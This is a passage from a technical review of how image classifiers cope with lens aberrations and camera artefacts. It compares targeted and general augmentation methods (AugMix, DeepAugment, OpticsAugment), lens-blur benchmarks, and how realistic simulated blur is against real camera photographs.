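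They then fitted a line to the loss in F1 score as a function of $D_f$ and took its slope as the classifier's sensitivity to $f$. The F1 score combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and averaging it over classes gives rare organisms as much weight as common ones. No single feature stood out, but the features with the steepest slopes included the variation of saturation and of green values within an image, several measures of shape and size, the angle of the organism, and blur, which the first check had cleared.

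The slopes are only a rough guide. Ten days are few for comparing 67 features, many of which overlap, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. A steep slope also doesn't mean that a feature caused much of the loss, because the loss also depends on the distance. A slope of 1 over a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a loss of 0.05, whereas a slope of 0.5 over a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a loss of 0.1. The slopes show only correlation, since the researchers did not vary each feature separately.

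None of the 67 numbers measures chromatic aberration. Colour fringes would affect the variation in saturation and green, but so would pigment, lighting or cloudy water. The lens stayed the same, so a change in its aberrations is an unlikely cause, although organisms further from the plane of focus would have more coloured blur around them. To test for this, the researchers would need another measurement, such as the displacement between red and green edges described earlier.

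### Remedies for the plankton classifier

Since colour was among the sensitive features, Chen and colleagues tried standardising it, but accuracy did not improve. This isn't evidence against colour as a cause, because the procedure, as they describe it, left the colour differences between days in place. They subtracted the same average from every image and divided by the same standard deviation, both calculated from the training set. Correcting the counts for the classifier's known error rates did not help either, which makes sense if those error rates had changed.

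Choosing augmentations to match the sensitive features did help. The researchers changed the images' colour, brightness and perspective, blurred, sheared and shifted them, and cropped and resized them. On all ten days, MobileNet did better with this targeted set than with no augmentation, with flips and rotations alone, or with a larger set that also altered contrast and sharpness. The three kinds of augmentation gave similar results on the original test set, so the researchers could not have identified the best one from nominal accuracy alone.

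They also compared eight networks and chose BEiT, a vision transformer. Three copies of BEiT, trained separately, each classified the image, and the program combined their scores with a geometric mean. If the three give a class scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.60 and the geometric mean 0.20, so one very low score nearly rules the class out. Finally, the program classified each image at four different rotations and averaged the results. The table gives BEiT's results on all ten days together:

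| Measures used | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 78.2% | 0.67 |
| Targeted augmentation | 79.3% | 0.72 |
| Rotated copies | 79.5% | 0.70 |
| Three networks | 82.1% | 0.70 |
| Three networks and targeted augmentation | 81.8% | 0.75 |
| Rotated copies and targeted augmentation | 81.2% | 0.75 |
| Three networks and rotated copies | 82.4% | 0.71 |
| All three measures | 82.9% | 0.76 |

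Combining three networks improved accuracy the most, and it requires no diagnosis. The augmentation based on the diagnosis added 1.1 points by itself and 0.5 points on top of the other two measures. It raised the F1 score more, from 0.71 to 0.76 in the second case, so it probably helped mainly with the rarer organisms. The diagnosis may not have been needed for these gains, because colour changes, blur and cropping are common augmentations that many developers would have tried anyway. The researchers did not test each augmentation separately, so the contribution of blur, the only lens fault among them, is unknown.

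In most of the remaining errors, the classifier confused "unknown" with "rotifers", a broad class of tiny animals. Some of these may not be errors, since an image that the experts could not identify may well show a rotifer. The classifier can also withhold an answer when its score is low. At a threshold of 0.9, it classified 63% of the images, and average precision (the share of its answers that are right) rose from 0.78 to 0.92.

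The final accuracy of 83% is probably a little too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the network and the remedies by their results on the same ten days. They acknowledge this and plan to check the final classifier on new, randomly chosen days.

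## Whether general augmentation covers artefacts nobody simulated

Atif and colleagues chose their training alterations with a particular camera in mind, as did Chen and colleagues. A developer who doesn't know which faults will occur can instead use general augmentation, which alters training pictures in many ways without imitating any particular fault. AugMix and DeepAugment are two well-known methods. If they protected a classifier from poor lenses as effectively as simulated lens blur does, developers would not need to simulate lenses.

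### How AugMix alters a picture

Hendrycks and colleagues published AugMix in 2020. For each training picture $x$, the program does the following:

1. It makes three copies and applies a random chain of one to three simple operations to each. These include rotating, shearing or shifting the picture, reducing the number of brightness levels, and inverting the brightest pixels.
2. It draws three random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and blends the copies in these proportions.
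3. It draws a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the result with the original:

$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th chain of operations.

4. It repeats the first three steps to get a second altered picture $x''$, and adds a penalty to the loss if the network gives different answers for the three versions:

$$L(f(x),y)+\eta\,\mathrm{JS}\bigl(f(x),f(x'),f(x'')\bigr)$$

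The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the three lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the list contains no blur. But blending shifted copies of a picture blurs it anyway. If the chains only shift the picture, by $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ pixels, the blend is the same as a convolution with the kernel

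$$k=m\,\delta_0+(1-m)\sum_i w_i\,\delta_{t_i},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the kernel that moves a picture by $t$ pixels. Suppose $m$ is 0.5, one copy moves a pixel to the left, another moves a pixel to the right, both have a weight of 0.5, and the third copy has no weight. The kernel is then 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, the same one that blurred the red channel in the six-pixel example. Most shifts are larger than this, so the usual result looks more like a double exposure than a smooth blur.

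AugMix always moves the three colour channels together, so it can imitate some of the blur of a poor lens but none of the colour separation.

### DeepAugment and three other methods

DeepAugment (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) uses a second neural network to distort the pictures:

1. The program takes a network that turns one image into another, such as one trained to enlarge photographs.
2. It damages this network at random, for example by setting some weights to zero, reversing their signs or altering the values that pass between layers.
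3. It sends a training picture through the damaged network and keeps the distorted output with the original label.
4. The classifier trains on the distorted pictures together with the ordinary ones.

Suppose DeepAugment randomly damages a network with a single filter, which copies the red channel with weights of 0, 1, 0. If the weights become 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, the red row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1. With green and blue unchanged, the edge turns dark red and pale cyan, as it does when a lens blurs the colours unequally. If the weights become −0.2, 1.4, −0.2, the row becomes 0, 0, −0.2, 1.2, 1, 1, the same overshoot as in an over-sharpened photograph. Real image-to-image networks have many layers, so their distortions are more complicated, but DeepAugment could easily produce coloured blur without anyone having modelled a lens.

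NoisyMix (Erichson and colleagues, 2022) blends pairs of pictures, either as pixels or inside the network, along with their labels. It also adds noise and trains the network to give stable predictions. Stylised training, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018), repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which destroys the original textures and keeps the outlines. Adversarial training searches for the small pixel change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture.

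### The argument for variety

The case for general augmentation has two premises:

1. Nobody can list every artefact that a camera may produce in future.
2. Training on varied alterations makes a network less sensitive to alterations that were not among them.

The conclusion is that variety can replace simulation.

The first premise is true of cameras in general, which can ice over, lose pixels or get a faulty software update. It is weaker for lenses, because they have only a few common aberrations and a program can simulate all of them.

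Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can become less sensitive to lens blur and still be much more sensitive than training on lens blur would make it. The conclusion also requires a third premise, that the indirect protection is about as strong as direct protection. This means that $T_c$, the share of the gain that carries over, must be close to 1.

Opponents reject or limit the second premise. They argue that training on altered pictures helps only against artefacts that resemble the alterations, and that a method seems general only because its alterations include something similar to the test artefacts. This overlap can go unnoticed, as with AugMix's accidental blur.

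### Early evidence for the opposing view

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on pictures with one distortion and tested them on others. The networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on and very badly on most of the rest. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, dropped to chance level on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. People hardly notice the difference between the two. But these networks saw almost no variety in training, so the result is weaker evidence about AugMix than about training on one fault at a time. In Atif and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, too, training on a failure nearly always helped most against that same failure.

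Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the question for broader methods. They first needed a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's features $h$,

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(t(x))-h(x)\bigr],$$

and define the Minimal Sample Distance between an augmentation method $A$ and a corruption $C$ as

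$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\bigl\|\phi(a)-\bar\phi_C\bigr\|.$$

Here $a$ runs over a sample of the alterations that the method produces, and $\bar\phi_C$ is the average of $\phi$ over the corruption.

The measure uses the minimum distance between a method's alterations and the corruption because a varied method may produce something like the corruption only occasionally, and that may be enough. Suppose features have just two values and the corruption lies at (4, 0). One method produces alterations at (0, 3), (0, −3) and (3, 0), and another always produces (1, 1). Their average alterations are about equally far from the corruption, at 3.0 and 3.2, but the minimum distance is 1 for the first method and still 3.2 for the second.

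Mintun and colleagues found that this measure of similarity correlated strongly with accuracy on the corruption. They then selected new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Recent augmentation methods protected networks much less against these, so they warned that the methods may not generalise well beyond the existing benchmark. Researchers had mostly judged new augmentations by their ImageNet-C scores, so they may have favoured methods that happened to resemble its corruptions, even when they kept those exact corruptions out of training.

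A developer could also use the distance to judge whether AugMix or DeepAugment is likely to help with a particular lens. Computing it requires a set of photographs, the lens's blur kernels and one trained network, but no new training.

### Lens blur that helped against noise

Similarity does not explain all the results that Müller and colleagues report for OpticsAugment. The results for disc blur fit the theory, because the networks gained less on it than on the aberrations they had trained on, but the results for noise do not fit. The table gives the gains from OpticsAugment on two groups of ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over all severities, and the accuracies for one kind of noise.

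| Network | Gain on five kinds of blur, in points | Gain on four kinds of noise, in points | Gaussian noise at severity 3, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 9.1% → 22.4% |
| ResNet101 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 29.4% → 31.0% |
| DenseNet161 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.2% → 25.0% |
| MobileNet v3 large | 4.6 | 4.0 | 17.2% → 21.3% |
| EfficientNet b0 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 9.3% → 24.5% |

Training EfficientNet b0 on lens blur improved its performance on noise nearly three times as much as on other kinds of blur. Blur and noise look like opposites to a person. They may be more similar in a network's features, but Müller and colleagues did not measure this.

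The last column suggests a simpler explanation. The three networks that did worst on noise without OpticsAugment gained 13 to 15 points with it, while ResNet101, which was already fairly good, gained less than 2. All five then scored between 21% and 31%. The baselines had so little augmentation that adding almost any kind might have made the weakest less fragile. This supports a modest version of the second premise, that variety removes a network's worst weaknesses but gives little extra protection to a network that no longer has them.

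### AugMix against simulated lens blur

Müller and colleagues compared AugMix and OpticsAugment directly. The first table shows ResNet50 networks on ImageNet-1k, with accuracies for OpticsBench at each severity:

| Training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 54.6% | 45.3% | 29.8% | 20.6% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 60.3% | 53.6% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 21.3% | 40.8% |
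| OpticsAugment | 74.2% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 42.3% | 29.5% | 22.1% | 41.7% |

AugMix, which has no lens model, raised the average by 7.6 points. In this comparison, that was about 90% of the 8.5-point gain from OpticsAugment, which trained on the kernels used in the test.

Müller and colleagues describe the OpticsAugment network as the most robust across severities, although AugMix is 0.8 points better at severity 1. They also compare how far each network's accuracy drops from its clean accuracy, and OpticsAugment's drop is 4.2 points smaller than AugMix's. Of that difference, 3.3 points come from OpticsAugment's lower clean accuracy and only 0.9 from its higher accuracy on blurred images.

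For a developer choosing between these two networks, the clean accuracy matters more. OpticsAugment has its largest lead, 2.2 points, at severity 3. If a fraction $q$ of the pictures have that much blur and the rest are clean, OpticsAugment makes fewer mistakes only when

$$2.2\,q>3.3\,(1-q),$$

which means that at least 60% of the pictures must be badly blurred. Few cameras are that poor.

The results on ImageNet-100 are very different. A ResNeXt50 averaged 28.4% without augmentation and 50.1% with OpticsAugment, 11.6 points more than the same network trained with AugMix. The AugMix network must therefore have averaged about 38.5%, a gain of 10.1 points, which is just under half the gain from OpticsAugment.

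### Why the two comparisons disagree

The gain from AugMix was roughly the same in both comparisons, at 7.6 and 10.1 points. The gain from OpticsAugment fell from 21.7 points on ImageNet-100 to 8.5 on ImageNet-1k, which accounts for most of the difference between the two comparisons.

The choice of network is probably not the cause. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet50 gained more from OpticsAugment than the ResNeXt50 did, although the ResNet50 also trained for longer than its baseline.

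The training recipes are a more likely cause. On ImageNet-100, Müller and colleagues trained all versions of the ResNeXt50 themselves, with the same batch size and number of epochs. On ImageNet-1k, they trained only the OpticsAugment network, for 90 epochs with a simple recipe. They took the AugMix network from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and report that its training recipe isn't publicly available. That network may have been trained for longer or with better settings. Its clean accuracy is 1.4 points above the basic network's, which is consistent with a better recipe, but AugMix itself could also have caused the improvement.

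The ImageNet-100 comparison may be biased in the other direction. Müller and colleagues report training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If they also did this for the AugMix run, the network was trained on the altered pictures without the penalty for inconsistent answers, which is an important part of AugMix.

ImageNet-1k also has about ten times as many training photographs as ImageNet-100, from more cameras and in more varied conditions, so a network trained on it has probably seen more natural blur. The basic networks' results differ less than this suggests (33.2% on ImageNet-1k and 28.4% on ImageNet-100), but the ImageNet-1k network had to choose among ten times as many classes.

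The ImageNet-100 result is better evidence for comparing the methods, because the same people trained both networks under nearly the same conditions. The ImageNet-1k result is more useful to someone who plans to download a pretrained network. Training networks with both methods on ImageNet-1k, using the same recipe and including the consistency penalty for both, would show how much of the 11.6-point lead remains.

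### DeepAugment, NoisyMix and the weaker methods

A larger table by Müller and colleagues includes seven versions of ResNet50:

| Training | Clean | OpticsBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 74.3% | 49.3% | 25.0 |
| OpticsAugment | 71.4% | 45.2% | 26.2 |
| NoisyMix | 74.6% | 44.1% | 30.5 |
| AugMix | 74.4% | 43.7% | 30.7 |
| Newer standard recipe | 76.9% | 41.0% | 35.9 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 71.3% | 40.0% | 31.3 |
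| The same, then ordinary pictures only | 72.7% | 36.5% | 36.2 |

Compared with the previous ImageNet-1k table, AugMix and OpticsAugment both score about 3 points lower here on clean images and about 3 points higher on blurred ones. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from how they prepared the images, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

DeepAugment is the best evidence for the argument from variety. Without any lens simulation, it beat OpticsAugment by 4.1 points on lens blur and 2.9 on clean pictures. It has the fifth-highest accuracy on OpticsBench of all 72 models, almost equal to that of ConvNeXt large, which has several times as many weights. On astigmatism at severity 5, the DeepAugment network loses 52 points, compared with almost 65 for an ordinary ResNet50.

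But DeepAugment hardly protects against coma. OpticsAugment does better on coma and trefoil at severity 3, and even AugMix does better on coma at severity 5. A developer who relied on DeepAugment's average would miss this weakness, so classifiers trained with general augmentation still need to be tested on simulated lenses. The comparison between DeepAugment and OpticsAugment also has the same flaw as the one with AugMix, because DeepAugment's training recipe is unpublished and OpticsAugment was trained for only 90 epochs.

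Both versions of stylised training score below the newer standard recipe in this table, but the comparison may be unfair because the standard recipe is much longer and already includes general augmentations such as mixup and CutMix. A better comparison would be the basic ResNet50, which scored 33.2% in the other set-up. If the change of set-up added 3 points to its score too, it would score about 36% here. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together would then have gained about 4 points, and the further round of training on ordinary pictures would have lost them again.

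Müller and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet50 and found that it wasn't robust to lens aberrations. This may be because adversarial training protects a network against any sufficiently small change to an image, while strong lens blur makes much larger changes. The network that Singla and colleagues used for explanations, for example, was trained to withstand changes of size 3 or less, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so if blur changes them by a typical 5% of the full range, the total change is $0.05\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx19$, more than six times that limit.

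### Large pretrained models

Training on hundreds of millions of web photographs exposes a model to many kinds of image damage without any deliberate augmentation. LAION-C, the 2025 benchmark by Li, Klein and colleagues, tests whether this exposure helps with damage that is rare on the web, using six artificial distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to these models. The distortions were difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people had handled unfamiliar distortions far better than networks did.

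This gives some support to the second premise, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the best models also differ from older ones in size, architecture and training method. Also, none of the six distortions is a lens blur. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a large model with and without general augmentation and then tests both versions on simulated aberrations.

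*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that data augmentation is still a dominant approach for smaller models and has consistent benefits. That doesn't contradict Mintun and colleagues if researchers still measure the benefits on the usual benchmarks. *Suppress and Diversify* also finds that under Gaussian noise and fog, the features that withstand the damage become scarcer from layer to layer. If lens blur has the same effect, a method that strengthens the deeper layers might help with artefacts nobody has listed. This is a guess, because noise and fog are both standard test corruptions.

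### Using both kinds of augmentation

Developers can use general and optical augmentation together. The earlier ResNet50 experiments on ImageNet-100 tested each kind alone and both together, using a simple training recipe and a strong one that included CutMix, mixup and RandAugment. With the simple recipe alone, the network scored 36.2% on OpticsBench. Switching to the strong recipe added 9.0 points, but accuracy on clean pictures also rose by 6.0, so at most a third of the gain was specific to blur. Adding OpticsAugment to the simple recipe raised the score by 25.2 points. Making both changes raised it by 39.2, more than the sum of the separate gains. The earlier doubts about training length and the choice of kernels apply here too. Still, OpticsAugment added 30 points on top of the strong recipe, which it could not have done if that recipe had already covered lens blur.

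Combining OpticsAugment with AugMix was harder. When Müller and colleagues applied one after the other at full strength, training failed to converge and accuracy was low, presumably because too many pictures became unrecognisable. They then varied the strengths at random for each picture by drawing four numbers that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely (a flat Dirichlet distribution). The first number sets the strength of AugMix and the second that of OpticsAugment. The other two are unused, but they take up part of the total, so both methods are rarely strong at once.

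This version did converge. On the 19 common corruptions, the average accuracy of an EfficientNet b0 trained with both methods was 3.4 points higher than that of one trained with OpticsAugment alone. For a MobileNet, the gain was 1.2 points. The EfficientNet's gains were largest where its accuracy with OpticsAugment alone was low. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 32.8% on speckle noise at severity 4, and from 29.0% to 40.8% on reduced contrast at severity 3. On heavily pixelated pictures, which lack fine detail, like blurred ones, its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 46.0%.

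The combination lowered accuracy on OpticsBench, but the researchers do not report by how much. They do give figures for OpticsBenchRG, which uses recoloured kernels that neither version was trained on. The combination lowered the EfficientNet's average accuracy on that benchmark by only 0.5 points and raised the MobileNet's by 0.1. The loss was concentrated in certain aberrations, such as astigmatism at severity 3, where the EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

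Some of the loss on lens blur may come from the random weighting. Each of the four weights averages 0.25 and exceeds 0.5 only one time in eight. When OpticsAugment is used alone, its blending weight averages 0.5 and exceeds 0.5 half the time. The combined training therefore probably contained much less lens blur, and AugMix itself may have done no harm. A developer could test this by picking one of the two methods at random for each picture and applying it at its usual strength. The pictures assigned to OpticsAugment would then be as blurred as when it is used alone.

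## Whether results from simulated lenses hold for real cameras

Müller and colleagues used a program to blur both their test and training pictures. Their figures for accuracy lost and regained therefore apply to real cameras only if the program changes a picture much as a lens does.

### Blurring light and blurring a file

In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor records it and the image processor handles the data, whereas Müller and colleagues add blur afterwards, to the finished image file.

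The processor's brightness adjustment alone makes a visible difference. Image files do not store values in proportion to the light. The common sRGB curve gives dark tones more of the range, so a pixel that receives 25% of the maximum light gets a value of about 0.54, and one that receives 75% gets 0.88. In the earlier six-pixel example, with blur in the red channel only, the order changes the red values next to the edge:

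| Order | Pixel 3 (black side) | Pixel 4 (white side) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens blurs the light, then the camera applies the curve | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| A program blurs the finished file | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The camera would record a red fringe more than twice as strong on the dark side, and a cyan tint about half as strong on the bright side.

Blurring a finished photograph also smooths its noise, which a real lens cannot do because it acts before the sensor records the image. With kernel weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, independent noise in neighbouring pixels falls to $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.5^2+0.25^2}\approx0.61$ of its original strength, so the simulated picture is less noisy than the real one would be.

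Finished photographs also carry some blur from the lens that took them. When a program adds more, the squares of the two blur widths add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}$$

If the blur already in the image has a width of 0.5 pixels and the program adds 3, the total is 3.04, so the existing blur hardly matters. If the program adds only 0.5, the total is 0.71, which is 41% more than intended. The existing blur therefore matters mainly when simulating good lenses, and resizing the image will usually have shrunk it.

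### Which way the omissions push the results

Müller and colleagues list most of the omissions shown in the next table but do not estimate how each would change accuracy. The direction of each effect in the table is inferred from how cameras work, not measured.

| Left out | The measured loss is probably | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Variation of blur within one picture | Too large for whole photographs, about right for small crops | The main subject is often near the centre, where most lenses are sharper |
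| Depth | Too small when the subject is out of focus | Defocus adds to the other aberrations |
| Flare and scattered light | Too small | Haze lowers contrast, and ghost images add false shapes |
| Sensor noise | Too small in dim light | Blur weakens fine detail, and noise then hides more of it |
| Colour filter mosaic | Uncertain | Demosaicing adds false colours to fine patterns, but a blurry lens removes some of those patterns |
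| Image processor | Uncertain | Sharpening and fringe correction undo some of the damage, while noise suppression and compression add to it |
| Manufacturing faults | Too small | LensCorruptions uses lenses as designed, and many actual copies are somewhat worse |

These errors do not simply add up. Noise, for instance, also lowers accuracy with a sharp lens, so only the additional harm it does to blurred pictures should be attributed to the poor lens. In very dim light, a classifier may already be failing with the sharp lens, in which case its accuracy could not fall much further with the poor one.

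### A simulation that follows the camera

Research on removing blur gives some idea of which omissions matter. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, create pairs of sharp and blurred pictures for training a deblurring network. A compound lens is one with several glass elements, as in almost every camera. Their program keeps the steps in the camera's order:

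1. It takes the unprocessed sensor data of a sharp photograph and converts them to colour values proportional to the light.
2. It estimates the distance of every pixel with a neural network.
3. It picks one of 700 published lens designs and a focusing distance at random.
4. It divides the scene into layers by distance and calculates a PSF for each layer.
5. It blurs each layer and stacks the layers from back to front, so that a blurred foreground partly covers what is behind it.
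6. It converts the result back to sensor data, adds noise and runs a simulated image processor.

For step 5, let $C_i$ be the picture of layer $i$, $A_i$ a mask that is 1 where the layer has content and 0 elsewhere, and $P_i$ the layer's PSF. The composite after layer $i$ is

$$B_i=P_i*C_i+(1-P_i*A_i)\,B_{i-1}.$$

For example, where the blurred mask has a value of 0.7, 30% of the background shows through. A single convolution of the whole image, as in OpticsBench, cannot produce such a soft boundary between a near object and a distant one.

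Lee and colleagues then removed one component at a time, retrained the deblurring network and tested it on RealDOF, a set of real out-of-focus photographs. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $10\log_{10}(1/E)$ decibels for pixel values from 0 to 1, where $E$ is the mean squared difference from a sharp reference photograph.

| Training pictures | PSNR on real photographs |
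|---|---|
| Full simulation | 24.74 dB |
| One distance for the whole scene | 24.54 dB |
| No noise or image processor, blur applied to the finished picture | 23.49 dB |
| Gaussian blur of matching size instead of lens PSFs | 22.34 dB |

Replacing the lens PSFs raised the squared error the most, by about 74%. Blurring the finished picture raised it by about a third. Leaving out depth made little difference to the average error, but the network trained without it left artefacts where sharp and blurred regions met.

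This is good evidence that blur shape and the order of operations matter to a deblurring network. A classifier has an easier task, because it can ignore errors in brightness or fine texture that a deblurring network must correct. The ranking is still a reasonable guide to what a lens benchmark should add next. It supports Müller and colleagues' use of proper lens PSFs, and it suggests adding a simulation of the processor before adding depth.

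Training on the full simulation also compared well with training on real data. On three sets of real photographs, a network trained on the simulation scored 26.62, 24.74 and 24.73 dB, while one trained on real pairs from a single camera scored 25.95, 25.03 and 26.11 dB. That same camera took the third set. Lee and colleagues attribute their own network's lower scores to flaws in the reference photographs. To get a sharp reference, a photographer has to photograph the scene again with a narrower aperture, but something may have moved, the brightness may have changed, or part of the scene may still be out of focus.

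### Lenses that someone could build

OpticsBench adds one Zernike shape at a time to a baseline lens, and other researchers draw random mixtures of these shapes. In *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prefer lenses that a manufacturer could build, because the faults of such lenses are closer to those found in practice. An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), also criticises databases of Zernike mixtures for their unrealistic distribution.

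The objection is to the mixtures, not to the shapes themselves, which Lee and colleagues also fit to the rays they trace through real designs. A random mixture probably lacks the connection between aberrations. A lens designer trades one aberration off against another, and the same glass surfaces determine the blur in every colour and at every position in the frame. A random mixture might have strong coma at the centre and none at the edge, which is impossible in a well-centred lens made of round elements.

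Commercial lens designs are mostly secret, so Qian and colleagues had a program design the lenses for their 2026 benchmark. The program varies the number of elements, the position and size of the aperture and the field of view, and searches for lenses that obey physical limits. The resulting library has 873 lenses for training and 120 for testing. The researchers checked their simulation against Zemax, a widely used optical design program. For a lens with a single element, the light spot sizes from the two programs differed by no more than about 1 micrometre on average. The researchers also compared simulated pictures with real photographs by eye, and both show similar colour fringes. Nobody manufactured the 120 test lenses.

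A library of buildable lenses can be biased too. Qian and colleagues (2025) report that enlarging an older, automatically generated library hardly improved the networks trained on it, because whole types of blur were missing. They added aspheric (non-spherical) surfaces and small errors in the distance between lens and sensor. They also sorted the lenses into 18 groups, by three levels of severity and six patterns of variation across the frame, and sampled every group equally. Like LensCorruptions, their library therefore covers many kinds of lens but doesn't reflect how common each one is.

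It is less clear how much a realistic mixture changes classification accuracy. The best-performing models differ between LensCorruptions and OpticsBench, but LensCorruptions is also much milder, so the mixture may not explain the difference.

### Photographing the test pictures again

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a real camera instead of simulation. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on or off, varying the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Under each lighting condition, they photographed each test picture with 27 combinations of manual settings and five times with automatic exposure.

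A ResNet50's accuracy was 86.3% on the original pictures, but it averaged 50.2% across the manual settings and fell to 32.2% with automatic exposure. It reached 80.1% with the best settings, although the researchers chose those settings by measuring accuracy on the same test pictures.

To make the successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed them under six kinds of lighting, which gave 192,000 photographs (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025). *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this as a more realistic test of room lighting than photographing a screen, because a print gives off no light of its own. It was also harder, with the average accuracy of the twelve models falling from 90.7% on the originals to 34.2% with automatic exposure and 21.4% over the manual settings.

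In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with different augmentations. In some runs they replaced half of these pictures with photographs taken off the screen:

| Fine-tuning pictures | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same with basic colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
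| The same with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring, half of the pictures photographed | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All augmentations, half of the pictures photographed | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

AugMix and DeepAugment added 5.7 points on the simulated damage in ImageNet-C but subtracted 1.3 on real photographs. The small loss may be chance, but there was clearly no gain comparable to the one on ImageNet-C. This fits the warning by Mintun and colleagues that benchmark gains may not carry over to other kinds of damage. Photographed training pictures added 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES, but they came from the same studio as the test photographs. This is therefore another case of training on the damage used in the test, though with different pictures and slightly different settings.

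A second comparison in the same paper favours augmentation. A ready-made ResNet50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% over the manual settings, 11.2 points more than the basic ResNet50. But Baek and colleagues report that the augmented network was pretrained on a much larger collection, so the gain may have come from the additional pictures. Alternatively, these augmentations may need full training to help, and fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures may be too brief.

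Neither dataset tests the lens simulations, because the researchers did not vary the lens. They did not control colour fringes, coma or astigmatism separately, and Baek and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that they did not evaluate radial distortion. The photographed screens and prints also have no depth. Changing the aperture alters several aberrations, but f/16 lets in only about a tenth as much light as f/5.0, so the sharper pictures are also darker.

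The existing photographs would allow a partial test. Comparing pictures taken at f/5.0 and ISO 250 with pictures taken at f/16 and ISO 2000, at the same shutter speed, would separate the effect of aperture from that of brightness. The eightfold increase in ISO nearly offsets the light lost to the smaller aperture, though the f/16 pictures would be noisier. For a direct test, a researcher could photograph the prints through several lenses on one camera body, measure each lens's PSF, and blur the original pictures with it. If the simulated and photographed pictures reduced a classifier's accuracy by the same amount, relative to a good lens, the simulation would be adequate for that camera.

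### Choosing a better photograph

Baek and colleagues' 2025 paper is mainly about a remedy that leaves the classifier unchanged. Their program, called Lens although it involves no new optics, photographs a scene with several camera settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a basic ResNet50's accuracy rose from 17.6% with automatic exposure to 43.3% with Lens. The augmented ResNet50's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 65.1%, so Lens and augmentation worked well together.

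Taking all 27 shots takes 2.4 seconds. Using only fast shutter speeds cuts this to 0.16 seconds, but two small networks then lose about 8 to 10 points on the prints. The method can also pick a bad picture if the classifier gives a wrong label high confidence. It helps less with lens faults, because aperture is the only setting that affects them and many phone and car cameras have a fixed aperture.

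### Correcting the picture before classification

A developer can also try to remove the lens fault from the file. Aberration correction takes a blurred picture and estimates the sharp one. If the program knows the PSF, it can use the Wiener filter, a classical method that works on each spatial frequency separately:

$$\hat F=\frac{K^{*}}{|K|^2+r}\,G$$

$G$ is the Fourier transform of the blurred picture, $K$ is the Fourier transform of the blur kernel, $K^{*}$ is the complex conjugate of $K$, and $r$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. Suppose $r$ is 0.01. Where the lens keeps half the contrast ($K=0.5$), the filter multiplies the remaining contrast by 1.9, which brings it to 96% of the original. Where the lens keeps a tenth, the filter multiplies by 5, which brings the contrast to only half the original and makes the noise five times as strong. Where $K$ is zero, as it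 is for the finest pattern under the three-weight kernel, the filter cannot restore any contrast.

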